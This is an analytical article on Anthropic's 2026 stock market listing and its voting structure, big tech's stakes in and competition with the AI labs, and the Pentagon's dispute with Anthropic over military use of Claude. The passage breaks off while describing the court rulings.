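Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Until then it had raised its money privately, much of it from Amazon and Google. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reported a price of $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had first proposed. The listing was the largest stock market debut in history, ahead of SpaceX's in June, which raised about $75 billion.

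Press reports put the amount raised at $81 billion, $107 billion or nearly $120 billion. Public investors bought 980 million shares for about $81 billion. Seven companies bought another $26 billion at the same price in a private placement, a sale open only to chosen buyers, which brought the total to $107 billion. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy 147 million more shares, which brought the final total to $119.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Anthropic estimated that it kept about $117 billion after fees, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

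The share price has swung widely since. On November 19 it opened at $111.50 and reached $114.99, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It closed that day at $97.17, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion (ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026)), and at $88.91 the next day. Pejic's *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026) reports that the price was about $82 a week before December 1 and more than $110 on December 1, after the stock joined a widely followed index. The price may swing partly because the public bought only about 6% of the company, so a fairly small number of trades sets the price for all of it.

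### What public money changes for the suppliers

Money from a supplier usually comes with conditions. In April 2026 Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, $30 billion of which depended on milestones (Fortune, 2026). AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic took delivery of AMD's chips and put them to use, which works rather like a rebate. Stock market investors don't care whose chips Anthropic uses.

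Anthropic still had suppliers among its investors after the listing, however. The seven buyers in the private placement were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, the memory maker Micron and an arm of TSMC. Some of their money had already been promised. Google paid about $10 billion of the $20 billion that Anthropic could still draw from it, leaving $10 billion, and AMD's $2.5 billion also counted towards its earlier promise. Anthropic therefore got $12.5 billion sooner and without the remaining conditions, but could expect that much less later.

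Amazon didn't take part. In July it was still offering Anthropic $15 billion, according to its quarterly filing, which Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* summarises. The offer expires 30 months after a "liquidity event". If the listing counts as one, Anthropic has until May 2029 to use the offer. Together, Amazon, Google and AMD could still provide $27.5 billion, less than a quarter of what Anthropic kept from the share sale.

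Anthropic can now turn down a supplier's investment if it dislikes the terms. Adding $117 billion to the $131 billion it already had would cover its scheduled computing payments until about the spring of 2029 without using any of its revenue, assuming the payments after September 2027 are evenly spread. But having money doesn't ensure that enough data centres exist. Anthropic already had plenty of money in the third quarter of 2026, when it had to rent expensive computing at short notice.

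Money from the stock market may also be hardest to raise when Anthropic needs it most. If demand for AI falls, customers will probably cut back and the share price will fall too. Anthropic would then have to sell many more shares to raise the same amount, and offers from suppliers would look attractive again. Anthropic, which had only $6.2 billion of debt at the time of the listing, could borrow instead, but Ortutay notes that lenders have already become more wary of AI companies.

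### Five classes of share

Most companies give each share one vote and an equal claim on profits. Anthropic separates the two:

| Class | Held by | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public, founders and other investors | yes | one per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | yes | none, unless the law requires it |
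| F | a company owned by the seven co-founders | no | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | no | elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | no | certain limited matters |

Only Class A shares are on sale to the public. Together they never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote, however many Anthropic issues. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that holders of these shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, or roughly 9% of the company in total.

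A Class N share has the same financial value as a Class A share, but its holder can't vote. It generally becomes a Class A share when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so such a buyer could vote the Class N shares that Amazon holds now and can't vote. Anthropic has also put Class N shares amounting to about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund.

Class F is a single share that lets the founders keep control after giving away 80% of their Anthropic equity, as each has pledged to do. New share sales don't dilute it. It disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, an old defence against takeovers that most large American companies have given up, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic needed existing shareholders to approve the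 founders' powers, and The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that it was seeking their approval.

Class T is also a single share, and it belongs to a trust meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The trust has five seats, one of them vacant. The current trustees are the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the think-tank head Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees choose new trustees, but must first notify a board committee that includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control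 Claude*), so its power lies mostly in choosing directors.

Class E may carry more power than the phrase "limited matters" suggests. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, so these matters presumably include the trust's own powers. In October the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the charter then in force that let shareholders override the trust without its consent. But two agreements that might limit the trust were still unpublished.

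### Two decisions

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish its computing contracts in full. Even if every Class A shareholder votes for the proposal, it gets 49.9% of the vote and fails, because the founders' company votes its 50.1% against it. Amazon and Google can't vote on the proposal.

Public shareholders decide the matter only if the founders can't reach a majority. In that case, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If 60% of Class A votes favour the pension fund's proposal, 60% of the Class F votes do too, and it passes. With seven founders, this can happen only if someone abstains or leaves, so it will probably be rare.

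Only the trust can remove the directors it elects. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, was one of those directors, according to loops. If shareholders were unhappy with him, the founders could not use their 50.1% to remove him. The general vote fills the other three seats. The trust cannot remove a founder who holds one of those seats, and neither can public shareholders as long as most of the founders support that founder.

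A board normally appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so the four directors chosen by the trust could vote to replace Dario Amodei in that job, although he might remain a director. In early October, however, the trust had filled only three of its four seats, leaving the board with six directors. If they had split evenly, the charter then in force would have let the chief executive break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

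Formal power can also fail in a crisis. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, who had no votes on the board. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that most of the directors who had removed him then left. Anthropic's trustees could face similar pressure if they replaced a popular chief executive, especially now that a falling share price would cost employees money the same day.

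### What Amazon and Google own

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, according to the prospectus figures Zinner gives, which exclude the slight dilution from the banks' extra shares. At the offer price, Amazon's stake was worth about $219 billion and Google's about $201 billion. Amazon had invested $8 billion by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years*, and another $10 billion in non-voting stock, according to its next quarterly filing (Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*). If Amazon invested nothing else, its stake was worth about twelve times the $18 billion it had put in.

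Much of this increase has already appeared in the two companies' profits, though neither has received the cash. When new investors pay more for a private company's shares, existing shareholders may have to revalue theirs and report the difference as income. Amazon reported $16.8 billion of such pre-tax gains in the first quarter of 2026. Of this, $12.3 billion came from a higher price for stock it already held, according to the filing quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). Most of the rest came from exchanging convertible notes (loans that can become shares) for stock. In the second quarter, Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic stock by another $50.5 billion.

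Alphabet's gains are larger but harder to trace to Anthropic. In the first quarter, about $28.7 billion of its $62.6 billion profit came from revaluing its holdings in private companies, primarily Anthropic (Fortune). In the second quarter, gains on its shareholdings came to $99 billion before tax and made up more than two-thirds of its earnings per share. Most of those gains came from Anthropic and SpaceX, but Alphabet didn't say how much came from each (Fortune).

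Anthropic's accounts record part of the same rise in its share price as a loss, because the more its shares were worth, the more it owed to holders of its convertible notes. Mowshowitz puts this loss at about $80 billion and rightly gives it little weight, since the company never had to pay it in cash.

These gains can reverse quickly. Amazon's profit fell 2.4% in the third quarter of 2026, to $20.7 billion, although its cloud business earned 55% more than a year earlier. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports that Amazon attributed the decline mainly to the comparison with the third quarter of 2025, which had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic. Now that Anthropic is listed, the value of Amazon's stake changes with the daily share price. It fell by about $22 billion between the close of the first day of trading and the close of the second, more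 than Amazon's entire profit for the third quarter of 2026.

### Does big tech own the labs?

Siegler argued in March 2026 that big tech increasingly owns the leading labs, and that people pay surprisingly little attention to this. He sees these investments as hedges, since Google would still profit from Claude if its own models lost to it. Investing also helps big tech companies counter their rivals' deals with the labs. He thinks they avoid controlling stakes only because control would attract regulators.

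The stakes are large. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, and Siegler's estimates for Nvidia and Microsoft, made before the later share sales, would add about 4 points. The total is close to the third of OpenAI that he thought Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia would own. But "increasingly" is only partly right. More big tech companies now own parts of the labs, and their stakes are worth far more, but the older stakes haven't grown as percentages. Google had about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 and has slightly less now, despite investing billions more. Microsoft's share of OpenAI has probably fallen too.

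Owning shares in Anthropic gives Amazon and Google a claim on its future profits and perhaps some information about the company. The information advantage is probably smaller since the listing, because anyone can now read Anthropic's accounts. As suppliers and resellers, the two companies learn more from Anthropic's orders and its customers' bills than most shareholders could.

Neither controls the company, since neither can vote for a director or against a new contract with a competitor. They can vote only when the law requires it, and this narrow exception mostly protects a class of shareholders from changes to its own rights.

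Their influence therefore depends mainly on contracts. Zinner points out that suppliers' agreements govern when Anthropic can draw financing, which deliveries release a payment and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. He found no evidence that any supplier had used these rights to pressure Anthropic. Broadcom, already a supplier and a source of financing, bought about $1 billion of stock in the placement. If Anthropic ran short of money, Broadcom's role as a lender would matter far more than its shares, because a lender can demand better terms before agreeing to wait for repayment.

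Owning shares in a customer slightly reduces a supplier's incentive to overcharge it when their contract is renewed. If Amazon raised Anthropic's computing bill by $1 billion, it would gain $1 billion as a supplier and lose about $146 million as a shareholder, its 14.6% share of the fall in Anthropic's profit, leaving it about $854 million better off. Amazon's fear of losing a large customer is probably a stronger restraint.

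Amazon could also threaten to sell shares. It owns about 2.6 billion, more than twice as many as the public bought in the listing, so even rumours of a large sale could lower the price. A lower price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and would hurt the employees it pays partly in stock. But Amazon would also lose about $22 billion on its unsold shares if the price fell 10% below the offer price. Large early shareholders also usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell freely.

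Amazon's shares would gain votes if sold, but the buyers couldn't outvote the founders while Class F exists. In the distant future, once Class F is gone, investors who had bought a large block from Amazon or Google could have real influence over the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill.

Siegler's argument is thus much stronger about who will profit from the labs than about who runs them. If Anthropic succeeds, more than a quarter of the gains will go to two of its competitors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will pay no dividends, so for now the competitors can turn those gains into cash only by giving up part of their stakes.

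### OpenAI stays private for now

OpenAI has taken only the first step towards a listing. In June 2026 it announced that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus, which lets the SEC review a company's plans before the public sees them. It had not chosen a date and said "it may be a while" in the statement, which Allmind quotes. Ortutay reports that by November it did not plan to go public until 2027.

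OpenAI's accounts are a likely reason for it to wait. Pejic puts its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $10 billion and Anthropic's at $17 billion, and OpenAI's operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's. The multiple is so high partly because Anthropic came close to breaking even, but it still implies that OpenAI lost about $13.6 billion, or $1.36 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic lost about 3 cents. The two companies' accounting differs, though hardly by enough to explain the gap.

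Pejic, who writes about investing, thinks OpenAI is caught in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the last one. He says OpenAI has lowered its target for its private valuation to $1.25 trillion, and he expects the stock market to value the company at much less.

A rough comparison supports part of this. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The same multiple would value OpenAI at about $880 billion. At Anthropic's December 1 price, the multiple was about 29, which would value OpenAI at nearly $1.2 trillion. OpenAI's larger losses would justify a lower figure, though its very large consumer audience might justify a higher one. Pejic goes too far in concluding that only Anthropic and Google remain in the race. Anthropic's share price rose by about a third in a week, and it could considerably change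 the prospects for an OpenAI listing by the spring.

Until it lists, OpenAI has to raise money from private investors, several of which, including Amazon, are also its suppliers. Siegler cites press reports suggesting that a stock market listing may be one of the conditions for the remaining $35 billion of Amazon's investment, so the delay could be expensive.

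## Google, Meta and Microsoft as developers of their own models

Google has none of OpenAI's trouble raising money. Its parent company, Alphabet, made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). If the labs had displaced big tech, one would expect Google to fall behind them as a developer or to buy models from them. By the end of October 2026, Google had the highest-scoring model on a widely used independent test, although a well-informed research firm had thought that summer that it was falling behind for good.

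### Google in every layer

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. Most of this is Google's own TPU chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm, that the seventh-generation TPU costs 44% less per hour to own and operate than a comparable Nvidia chip. Google also avoids the profit margin that OpenAI pays its cloud providers.

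TPUs affect chip prices even for companies that don't use them. In November 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips because it could threaten to switch to TPUs, though it had not yet used any.

Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, with an operating margin of 36%. Google now sells complete TPU systems to a few customers as well as renting them out, and these systems were "a meaningful contributor" to that growth, according to Haranas (2026) in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*.

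But much of Google's computing power isn't available to the people who develop Gemini. About half goes to Google Cloud, and some of the rest runs advertising, maps and other products. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, had 46% of the chips Google was running at the end of 2025, including those used to serve Gemini's users, though the share could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The central estimate gives DeepMind 1.6 million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than OpenAI's 1.7 million. With all the chips Google was running, DeepMind would have had about twice as much computing power as OpenAI.

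### Chips for Anthropic or chips for Gemini

When Google rents or sells a TPU to Anthropic, it earns money but has one fewer chip for its own researchers. SemiAnalysis argued in several reports during the summer of 2026 that Google had badly misjudged this trade-off.

On July 9, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, described frontier AI as a race between OpenAI and Anthropic, from which Google had faded. They also warned that Meta could ruin its own lab by selling computing capacity long-term without a "clawback", the right to take it back. Another SemiAnalysis report that month applied the same argument to Google. It said Google had leased Anthropic up to a million TPUs with no right to recall them, which left its own models short of computing capacity, according to a summary by 台灣產經新聞網, *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026) ("OpenAI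 and Anthropic form a duopoly, Google falls to fifth after compute missteps").

*Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, August 7, 2026) estimated that Google was selling more than 20% of all the TPUs due between July 2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, with hundreds of thousands more going to Anthropic and Meta through the cloud. SpaceX and Meta, by contrast, were arranging to earn money from spare chips while keeping the option to take them back for their own researchers. Kan and colleagues thought Google's management lacked conviction and had chosen reliable cloud profits over an expensive attempt to build the best model. They put Google's chances of ever having the best model again at zero.

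Google has a financial incentive to sell TPU systems. Kan and colleagues estimate that it gets about $35 billion for each gigawatt it sells, at an operating margin in the low 30s percent, which yields about $11 billion of profit. By comparison, they estimate that Gemini's direct revenue was running at $12 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, before any costs.

This comparison leaves out what Gemini does for the rest of Google. Search took in $63.4 billion in the third quarter, or about $253 billion at an annual rate. If Gemini keeps even 5% of that from moving to ChatGPT, it saves Google about $12.7 billion of revenue a year, more than Gemini's direct sales. Nobody outside Google knows the real percentage, and Google may not either.

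If Google had kept a right to recall the chips, Anthropic would presumably have paid less for them or ordered fewer, because it could hardly plan its next model around chips that a competitor might withdraw. Anthropic did accept such a clause from SpaceX, but it kept the right to leave as well. Google might have been able to negotiate the right to recall perhaps a fifth of the chips with a year's notice. Google's own deal to rent computing from SpaceX suggests that it sold too much of its own capacity.

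SemiAnalysis also cited the departure of senior people as evidence. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind today's language models, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. On August 5, according to Kan and colleagues, Google announced that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would no longer run DeepMind day to day. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer, took over from him. Jeff Dean, who started the TPU programme, left to found a new lab with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals.

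Scarce computing may have driven some researchers away from Google, but Kan and colleagues also describe a slow, bureaucratic culture. Researchers who can raise billions for their own company also have reason to leave almost any employer. Google still makes money from some departures. Kan and colleagues observe that researchers who leave often take money from Google's venture fund and spend it on Google Cloud, where they rent Nvidia chips.

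### What Gemini 4 has changed

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out. It changed the tests during the autumn, so the scores below can't be compared across dates, but the positions can:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
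| September 2 | Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | third, behind two Claude models |
| September 30 | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| October 13 | Meta's Muse Wonder Full | 56 | joint second, behind Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October 28 | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | first |
| November 9 | Meta's Muse Wonder | 44 | well behind the leaders |
| November 18 | Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra |

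Gemini 4 Argon was Google's first large proprietary model in over seven months and scored 23 points more than the previous one, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google at first gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026). Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google first, less than three months after SemiAnalysis had given it no chance of getting there.

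OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google again within three weeks. But Neon, which anyone can buy, is close behind them and has largely closed the gap in coding, where Google had long been weak. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon scored 59 on a set of coding tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 58. Each task cost $6.86 with Neon and $15.47 with Fable. Google's cheap chips may explain part of this difference, though Google could also be accepting a lower profit to win customers.

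SemiAnalysis was therefore wrong about Gemini's prospects in 2026. Its argument about computing has been tested less, because Google had yet to deliver most of the TPUs in question when it released Gemini 4. Deliveries run to the end of 2027, so any shortage would show up in later models. Good scores also don't guarantee customers. Growth in the number of tokens that programmers bought directly from Google slowed from 60% in the first quarter to 38% in the second, and Kan and colleagues said in July that one earlier Gemini model did much better on tests than in real work.

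Pejic argued in December that the race was now between Anthropic and Google, basing his case for Google more on its money and reach than on Gemini's scores. Google can pay for better models from its own profits and already has a huge consumer audience. It looks weak in business sales, where Anthropic gets 55% of what companies spend on direct access to models. Pejic thinks this understates Google's position, because many companies get Gemini as part of Google's office software or a wider cloud contract. That is plausible, but such bundling also makes Google's real share very hard to check.

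The July and December forecasts both predicted a race between Anthropic and one other company, but they differed on which one. OpenAI had the second-best model in November, so there was little reason to leave it out on quality alone. The view of Evans (2026), a technology analyst, fits the year's results better. He wrote in July that the top few labs overtake one another every month or two and that none has a clear way to gain a lasting lead. *The Warring States Period Frontier Labs Edition* made a similar case the same month, listing five credible American developers and predicting that they would reduce one another's profit margins.

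### Meta builds

Pejic also says that in frontier AI, spending more money often leads directly to better models, and Meta is the obvious test of this claim. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025, Meta spent $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI, mainly to hire Scale's chief executive and best researchers, and offered some people pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In July 2026 Kan and colleagues counted five Meta data-centre projects of more than a gigawatt each. They projected that by the end of the year Meta would have more AI computing than either OpenAI or Anthropic, though Meta uses much of this to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram.

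Meta's large workforce may help too. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and is rewarded when a checker approves the result. Realistic tasks with reliable checkers are scarce and expensive. Meta has assigned about 3,000 engineers to create them and records what employees do on their computers, which shows how people do real work. Labs without such a workforce have to buy similar data from specialist companies.

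Meta's spending has so far brought its models near the frontier but not into the lead, and their progress has been uneven. In April its first Muse Spark model lagged behind free Chinese ones. By September its successor was third on the index, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reported that Muse Wonder Full was joint second at its launch in October, but Meta offers that model only to subscribers of its coding tool. The standard Muse Wonder, which other companies can build into their software, scored 44 in November (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026), 17 points below Gemini 4 Neon's score nine days later.

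Meta also has no obvious way to earn the money back. Patience (2026) points out in *Patience on AI* that Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell Muse Wonder. Three days after launching Muse Wonder, which is closed, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two desktop Macs. Some companies that might have paid for Muse Wonder will find the free model good enough.

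Giving a model away can still make sense for a company that makes its money from advertising. Suppose a free model can do a job for $1 in computing costs, and a lab's model does it a little better, which saves the customer another $2. The lab can't charge much more than $3, however useful the job is. Open-weight models can therefore limit the labs' prices without winning many customers, as Patience argues. Meta loses little from this, while OpenAI and Anthropic need high prices to pay for their computing. But free models don't stop people from spending time in ChatGPT instead of on Instagram, which is probably the greater danger to Meta.

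### Microsoft and Amazon mix

Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, buys others from Anthropic and trains some of its own. It released seven models in June 2026 and planned to replace OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own in some products to save money, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI model mania and the new chip gold rush* (2026).

Microsoft can save money with its own models even if they don't match the best ones. Suppose it handles 100 requests with a frontier model that costs $5 per request, or $500 in total. If its own $1 model can handle 60 of them well enough, the total falls to $260. Microsoft has to identify those 60 requests in advance, and it has released a small model, Microsoft-Decision-1, for this kind of routing. GitHub, the programming platform Microsoft owns, already uses routing in its Copilot Fusion tool, which divides coding work between Anthropic's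 and OpenAI's models. Artificial Analysis found that Copilot Fusion scored 2 points below Anthropic's own tool running Claude Opus 5.5, at half the cost per task.

Microsoft probably saves more when it replaces Claude with its own models than when it replaces GPT. It has to pay Anthropic for Claude, but it no longer owes OpenAI a share of revenue when it resells OpenAI's models, so most of the cost of those models is its own computing. It hopes to lower that cost with Maia 300, an in-house chip due in 2027.

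This approach still leaves Microsoft dependent on other companies for the hardest work. In their July report, Kan and colleagues judged that Microsoft had wasted both its early lead in coding tools and its access to OpenAI's technology. But Microsoft is in a stronger position than in 2023, when OpenAI was its only source of frontier models, because it can now bargain with two leading labs and do the simple work itself.

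Amazon has its own Nova models, but Stratechery rated Amazon's models poor in 2025, and Pejic writes that Amazon and Microsoft both rely heavily on other developers. Amazon has less reason than Microsoft to mind this reliance. It sells computing and makes a good profit from hosting Claude, so a successful Nova would partly compete with Amazon's best product.

### Apple buys

Apple makes small models that run on its devices but has no frontier model. In January 2026 it announced a multi-year deal with Google to base the next generation of its own models on Gemini.

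Buying AI models from other companies suits Apple better than it would suit Google or Meta. People use ChatGPT and Claude on iPhones, so better AI makes the phone more useful, whereas a chatbot can take searches away from Google. In mid-2025 Stratechery argued that Apple should either commit to a partner and accept some loss of control, or spend far more on its own models, perhaps by acquiring Mistral. It favored a partnership, with OpenAI as the natural choice.

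Apple's choice of Google supports the idea that big tech has kept its power. Apple had no competitive model, but it could choose among the leading developers because it controlled the phone, and it chose another big tech company. The risk is that Apple now depends on Google, which makes the rival Android system, for an important part of its own product. If Google demanded much more money at renewal, Apple could turn to OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would have to rework and retest whatever it had built on Gemini.

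### The phone or the better-known assistant

Gemini's app has reached 1 billion users, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on October 28, 2026. Google can promote Gemini on Android phones and in its search engine, which may help explain the figure. The figure doesn't show how much people use the app, though, since someone who opens it once by accident may count as much as someone who works with it all day. Visits to chatbot websites are a better measure of use, although they leave out the apps. In May, Gemini's website had only about half as many visits as ChatGPT's.

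Better models probably explain part of the threefold rise in Gemini's share over the previous year. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which Kan and colleagues thought was arguably the best model in the world at the time. Google then fell behind and went more than seven months without a new large model. The app still reached a billion users within a month of Gemini 4's first limited release, so much of its growth presumably came while Google's models were behind, which would be hard to explain without distribution.

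Google's search business is still growing despite competition from chatbots. Pichai said the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years, and search revenue rose 12%. Many of those searches now return an answer written by Gemini, so the model reaches a very large audience without people having to download anything.

Microsoft's experience shows how little distribution can achieve alone. It owns Windows and the most widely used office software, and has put its Copilot assistant into both. In 2025 Stratechery found it telling that Microsoft gave so few usage figures for most Copilot products. GitHub Copilot had an early lead among programmers but lost it to newer tools such as Cursor. Programmers quickly notice when one tool is better and can switch in minutes, whereas someone asking a phone for a recipe has much less reason to compare assistants.

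OpenAI has tried to build its own distribution, with mixed results. In July 2026 it retired its web browser, Atlas, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. Evans reports that OpenAI said it hadn't found the right design. Having the best-known assistant evidently wasn't enough to get people to switch browsers. OpenAI also plans to sell its own hardware, which would be a slower and more expensive way to reach people without going through Apple or Google.

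On this evidence, owning the phone or browser that people use has helped Google catch up with ChatGPT among consumers but not overtake it, and only when its model was about as good. The advantage will probably grow if the leading models stay similar in quality, because people will have less reason to look for a better one.

In business software, the product's owner may gain a different advantage by choosing which model to use. In October Google launched an agent for office work that decides for each job whether to use Gemini or Claude, based on quality and cost. Patience argues that whoever makes this choice owns the relationship with the customer. Anthropic gets paid when the agent picks Claude, but the customer deals with Google, which also sets the rules for choosing between its own model and Anthropic's.

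## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The US military is a small customer for the labs, but it can bar its contractors from using particular products in their work for it. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used this power against Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use Claude for everything the law allows. Two courts have since disagreed about how far the government could go in response.

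### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two lawsuits, gives the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic to work on Top Secret projects. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By the end of that month, Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreements with the same maximum value.

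Anthropic made special models for this work, called Claude Gov, and loosened its terms for them. The military could, for example, use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence or carry out offensive cyber operations. Anthropic still banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

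In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department wanted a clause allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be very grave. He also thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had never considered, so a promise to obey the law gave less protection than it seemed to.

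On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth required an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24, called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might compel it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to serve national defence. Lin pointed out that the first threat treats the company as a danger, while the second treats it as essential to national security.

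Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

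### What each measure forbids

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier from specified systems or contracts on security grounds. Hegseth made two on March 3, under different laws. Anthropic had to challenge them separately because disputes under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic brought the rest of its case before Lin in San Francisco.

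| Measure | What it forbids | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | federal agencies using Anthropic's technology | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's order | military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
| Designation under section 3252, a procurement law from 2010 | Anthropic supplying the department's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Lin struck it down |
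| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | the department and its contractors using Claude in the department's information systems | the D.C. Circuit upheld it |

The remaining measure is much narrower than the one in Hegseth's post. According to MeriTalk, it stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, but they can still buy Claude for other work.

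Its exact limits are less clear. The Justice Department told Lin's court that a contractor with an ordinary licence could use Claude to write software for the military, even for a national security system, as long as the delivered software didn't include Claude, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But that assurance concerned the section 3252 designation, which Lin later struck down. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). Cautious contractors may well do so, and Anthropic would then lose sales that the designation doesn't prohibit.

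### Sabotage, subversion and turning a doorknob

On March 26 Lin suspended the three measures before her, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the fourth while it considered the case. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin gave her final ruling for Anthropic on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company 2 to 1 on September 25.

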